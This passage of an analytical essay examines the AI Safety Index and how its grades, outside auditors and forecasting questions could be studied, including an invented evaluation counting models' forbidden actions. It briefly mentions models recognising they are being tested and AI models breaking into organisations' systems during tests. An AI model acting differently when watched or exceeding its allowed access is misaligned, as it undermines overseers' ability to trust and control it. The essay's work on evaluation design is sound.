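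Coverage can also be inaccurate. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, lists DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth, but Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The same story correctly puts DeepSeek just behind xAI, so a careful reader could spot the mistake. In principle, the error is a tiny natural experiment, because it changed what some readers believed about the ranking without changing either company.

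AI companies don't seem sure that safety is profitable. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear, but also says "the market will reward" trustworthy systems. Their article doesn't mention outside safety ratings. At least one large customer has penalised a company for restricting how its model could be used. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

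More money wouldn't necessarily make a company safer either. Anthropic has said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. If a better grade brought in enough revenue to buy another 100 units of research computing, and the company divided them the same way, 6 would go to safety and 94 to other research. Some of the 94 would probably make the models more capable and so harder to control. In the formula b = m × k + s, k (the effect of extra money on actual conditions) could therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether the extra safety work outweighs the extra capability.

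Anthropic's filing also suggests why companies might spend too little on safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation. If the public blames every developer for one company's accident, a careful company pays for all of its precautions but shares the benefit with its competitors. Grades could reduce this problem by helping customers tell the companies apart, provided the grades are based on more than documents.

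### Why the existing grades can't separate the routes

The four editions grade six, seven, eight and nine companies, for a total of 30 grades. To study how one grade affects the next, a researcher needs pairs of consecutive grades for the same company, and there are only 21.

Even a simple analysis would use up much of this information. Each of the eight companies with at least one such pair needs its own constant, because their practices differ for reasons unrelated to grades. Two more constants allow for stricter or more lenient editions, and the effect of the previous grade is the eleventh unknown. That leaves 10 pairs' worth of information to tell a pattern from chance. Comparing each company with its own average over so few editions would also make the previous grade look less influential than it is, because an unusually high score raises the company's average and makes the next score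 look lower by comparison.

More editions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still combine carry-over with the real response, as in the linear model. Differences between editions add another source of error. The seven companies rated in all of the last three editions gained an average of 0.24 points between July and December 2025, then lost 0.17 by July 2026. Most of the industry probably didn't become safer and then less safe within a year. In the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of American state laws for the first time, covering California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The institute told them not to treat the laws as a marking scheme, but the summary may still have raised their expectations.

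FLI's survey also included more detailed questions about companies' financial and other ties to outside evaluators. Reviewers then criticised Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying their outside testers. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ in the same edition. The ties may have existed all along, in which case the grade fell because reviewers had better evidence, not because OpenAI's practices got worse.

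How FLI chooses companies could provide a natural experiment. For the July 2026 edition, it based its choice partly on their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April. A company just inside the leading group may be no safer than one just outside it, yet only one gets a grade. A researcher could follow both and see whether the graded company changes its practices more. But FLI also considers a company's investment and region, and it kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten. With only a few companies near the cut-off, the comparison could suggest an effect but hardly prove one.

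### Study designs

Better evidence would require FLI or another rating organisation to change how it collects or publishes its ratings. The designs in the table can isolate different effects.

| Design | What it can isolate | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence files without company names | Reputation, including both carry-over and halo effects | Staff time to remove names and other clues | Experts may recognise the company |
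| Past grades shown at random | Carry-over | Little per reviewer, but it needs many reviewers | Returning reviewers remember the grades |
| A parallel panel of new reviewers | Carry-over among returning reviewers | A second panel | New reviewers may know the published grades |
| Unannounced indicators | Effort aimed at the published indicators | More evidence to collect for each edition | Such effort can be real, and an indicator is secret only once |
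| Pooled payment of auditors | Bias that arises when companies pay their own auditors | A common fund and access to internal records | Few companies to compare |
| Ratings recorded before publication | Pressure on raters and, with random release dates, the effect of publication | Someone trustworthy to hold the grades | The public has to wait for some of them |

Anonymising the companies is hard because anyone who works on AI safety will recognise Anthropic from a description of its framework. FLI could instead write a file about an invented company that combines real practices from several others. It could tell half the reviewers that the company has a good reputation and the other half that it has a poor one. Any difference in ratings beyond chance would come from reputation. The reviewers would have to agree beforehand that some files might be misleading.

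To measure carry-over alone, FLI could hide old grades at random, as in the design for country ratings. Hiding the grades of a different half of the companies from each reviewer would keep a strict reviewer from distorting the comparison.

The present panel is too small to measure this effect. Suppose that reviewers' grades for the same company typically differ by 0.7 points, that the old grades are 0.5 points away from what reviewers would now give, and that w is 0.3. Seeing the old grade would then move a new one by 0.15 points. If seven reviewers each graded all nine companies, they would produce 63 grades, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.18, which is larger than the effect. Halving the standard error takes four times as many grades. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would need about 40 reviewers. FLI says its current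 reviewers are volunteers, so the main difficulty would be finding enough qualified people rather than paying them.

A parallel panel would be easier to arrange. Suppose the old grades were 1.0 for company A and 2.0 for company B. New reviewers, who haven't seen them, give 1.6 and 1.4, while returning reviewers give 1.3 and 1.7. Both panels average 1.5, so neither is stricter. But each of the returning panel's grades is halfway between the old grade and the new panel's, which suggests w is 0.5. The new reviewers may differ in other ways, such as knowing less about the companies, so random assignment would still be better.

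Unannounced indicators would help measure presentational responses. FLI publishes its definitions, so companies know what the next edition will probably contain. FLI could write twice as many indicators as it needs, announce a random half, and collect evidence on the rest before revealing them. If scores rose by 0.5 points on the announced indicators and by 0.1 on the others, the extra 0.4 would come from effort aimed at the index.

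A company that ran a proper trial because FLI had announced an indicator on trials would still have improved its practice. To find out whether the company had neglected something else, FLI would also have to check whether its scores on the unannounced indicators fell. Comparing announced and unannounced indicators would be most useful within the same domain, because the same team at a company often handles both.

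FLI could also deposit its draft grades with a university or another third party before anyone at the companies sees them. Comparing the drafts with the published grades would reveal late changes like those World Bank staff made to Doing Business, though not earlier pressure on reviewers.

### Outside auditors

The 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors applies to the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, on 29 September 2026. The accord covers five of the nine companies in the July index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind (through Google), and xAI (through SpaceX). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of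 the board.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees aim to meet by then to review compliance.

The accord leaves out most of what made the Gujarat auditors more truthful. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies don't have to publish the results. A company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as the polluting plants under the old rules, and outsiders would struggle to tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

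Companies could instead adopt rules like the new ones in Gujarat, with a common fund that assigned and paid the auditors. To compare how strict the auditors are, the fund could give them all the same test system with, say, ten deliberate faults. If one auditor found nine faults and another found four, readers would know not to treat their reports as equivalent.

An experiment on pooled payment would also have too few companies. The six signatories can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even the strongest result, with all three companies under the new rules doing better than all three under the old ones, would have a 1 in 20 chance of happening by luck. Randomly assigning individual audits to the old or new rules, with several audits per company, would provide more comparisons. This would work well for measuring whether auditors report truthfully, but less well for measuring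 whether companies become safer, because all of a company's audits affect the same managers.

Anthropic has also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as keeping that promise, while making any slowdown in development depend on the rest of the industry. These evaluators would see far more than FLI's reviewers do. But they might come to identify with their colleagues at the company, or depend on it for access, so someone else should check a sample of their work.

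Congress may change who does the checking. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Government evaluators wouldn't need to please a client, but they could face pressure from officials who wanted something from a company, as World Bank staff did. Most parts of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, giving researchers time to measure conditions before the evaluators arrived.

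### Forecasting questions

AI risk forecasters could provide another check on the ratings, but only if their questions are about safety and not about the ratings. To answer "Will xAI get at least a D− in the next AI Safety Index?", a good forecaster would consider how strict the reviewers are, whether xAI will answer the survey and which indicators FLI will change. She could predict the grade correctly without knowing anything about how safely xAI's models behave.

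A question about publicly reported accidents is better, but a forecaster could answer it correctly just by expecting that nobody would notice or report them. PYMNTS reports that some organisations never noticed when AI models broke into their systems during tests in the summer.

The answer should therefore come from someone who runs the same test on every company, such as the firm behind the tracker that iAfrica describes. The question also has to fix the model, the date and the rule for deciding the answer. For example:

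> On 30 June 2027, an independent laboratory will choose the most capable model that the company sells to the general public. It will run the model on 1,000 unpublished tasks. Will more than 20 of the runs include an action that the model's written instructions forbid? The laboratory's report will determine the answer. If the laboratory publishes no report by 30 September 2027, the question will not be scored.

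Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training a model on them. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, so the laboratory should make the tasks resemble ordinary work as closely as possible. Choosing the model by a fixed rule also prevents the company from submitting its best-behaved one.

To estimate the effect of publication, researchers could ask forecasters the same question twice, once assuming that FLI publishes the company's grade in January and once assuming that it waits until the laboratory has finished. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of failure at 24 per cent with publication and 30 per cent without. She expects publication to lower the chance of failure by 6 percentage points.

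This works only if FLI decides by lottery which grades to delay. If FLI chose, a delay might signal something else, such as a dispute with the company about the evidence, and the second forecast would partly reflect that. After the lottery, the organisers score the forecast made for the result that was drawn and drop the other. Forecasters don't know which one will count, so they have reason to take care over both. The organisers should also keep the forecasts secret until the laboratory has reported, because a published forecast could influence a company just as a grade does.

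The same results could show how well the grades themselves predict failure. Suppose the laboratory tests 20 models and 4 fail. Predicting a 20 per cent chance of failure for every model would give an average squared error of 0.16. Suppose also that 1 of the failures is among the 10 models from companies with good grades, and the other 3 are among the 10 from companies with poor grades. Predicting 10 per cent for the first group and 30 per cent for the second would give an error of 0.15. The second group fails three times as often as the first, but using the grades reduces the error by only 0.01. It would take many more than 20 models to distinguish such an improvement from luck.

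Publication can make a forecast's error misleading. Suppose there are two groups of 10 models from companies with poor grades, and each model has a forecast 30 per cent chance of failure based on its company's grade. FLI withholds the grades of one group, and 3 of its models fail, as forecast. It publishes the grades of the other group, the companies fix some of their problems, and only 1 model fails. The average squared error is 0.21 for the first group and 0.13 for the second. The error is smaller in the second group, even though the forecast was 20 percentage points too high, because rarer failures are easier to predict. To judge whether the grades were accurate, one should compare the forecast and actual failure rates in the group whose grades FLI withheld. The difference in failure rates between the two groups gives an estimate of the effect of publication.
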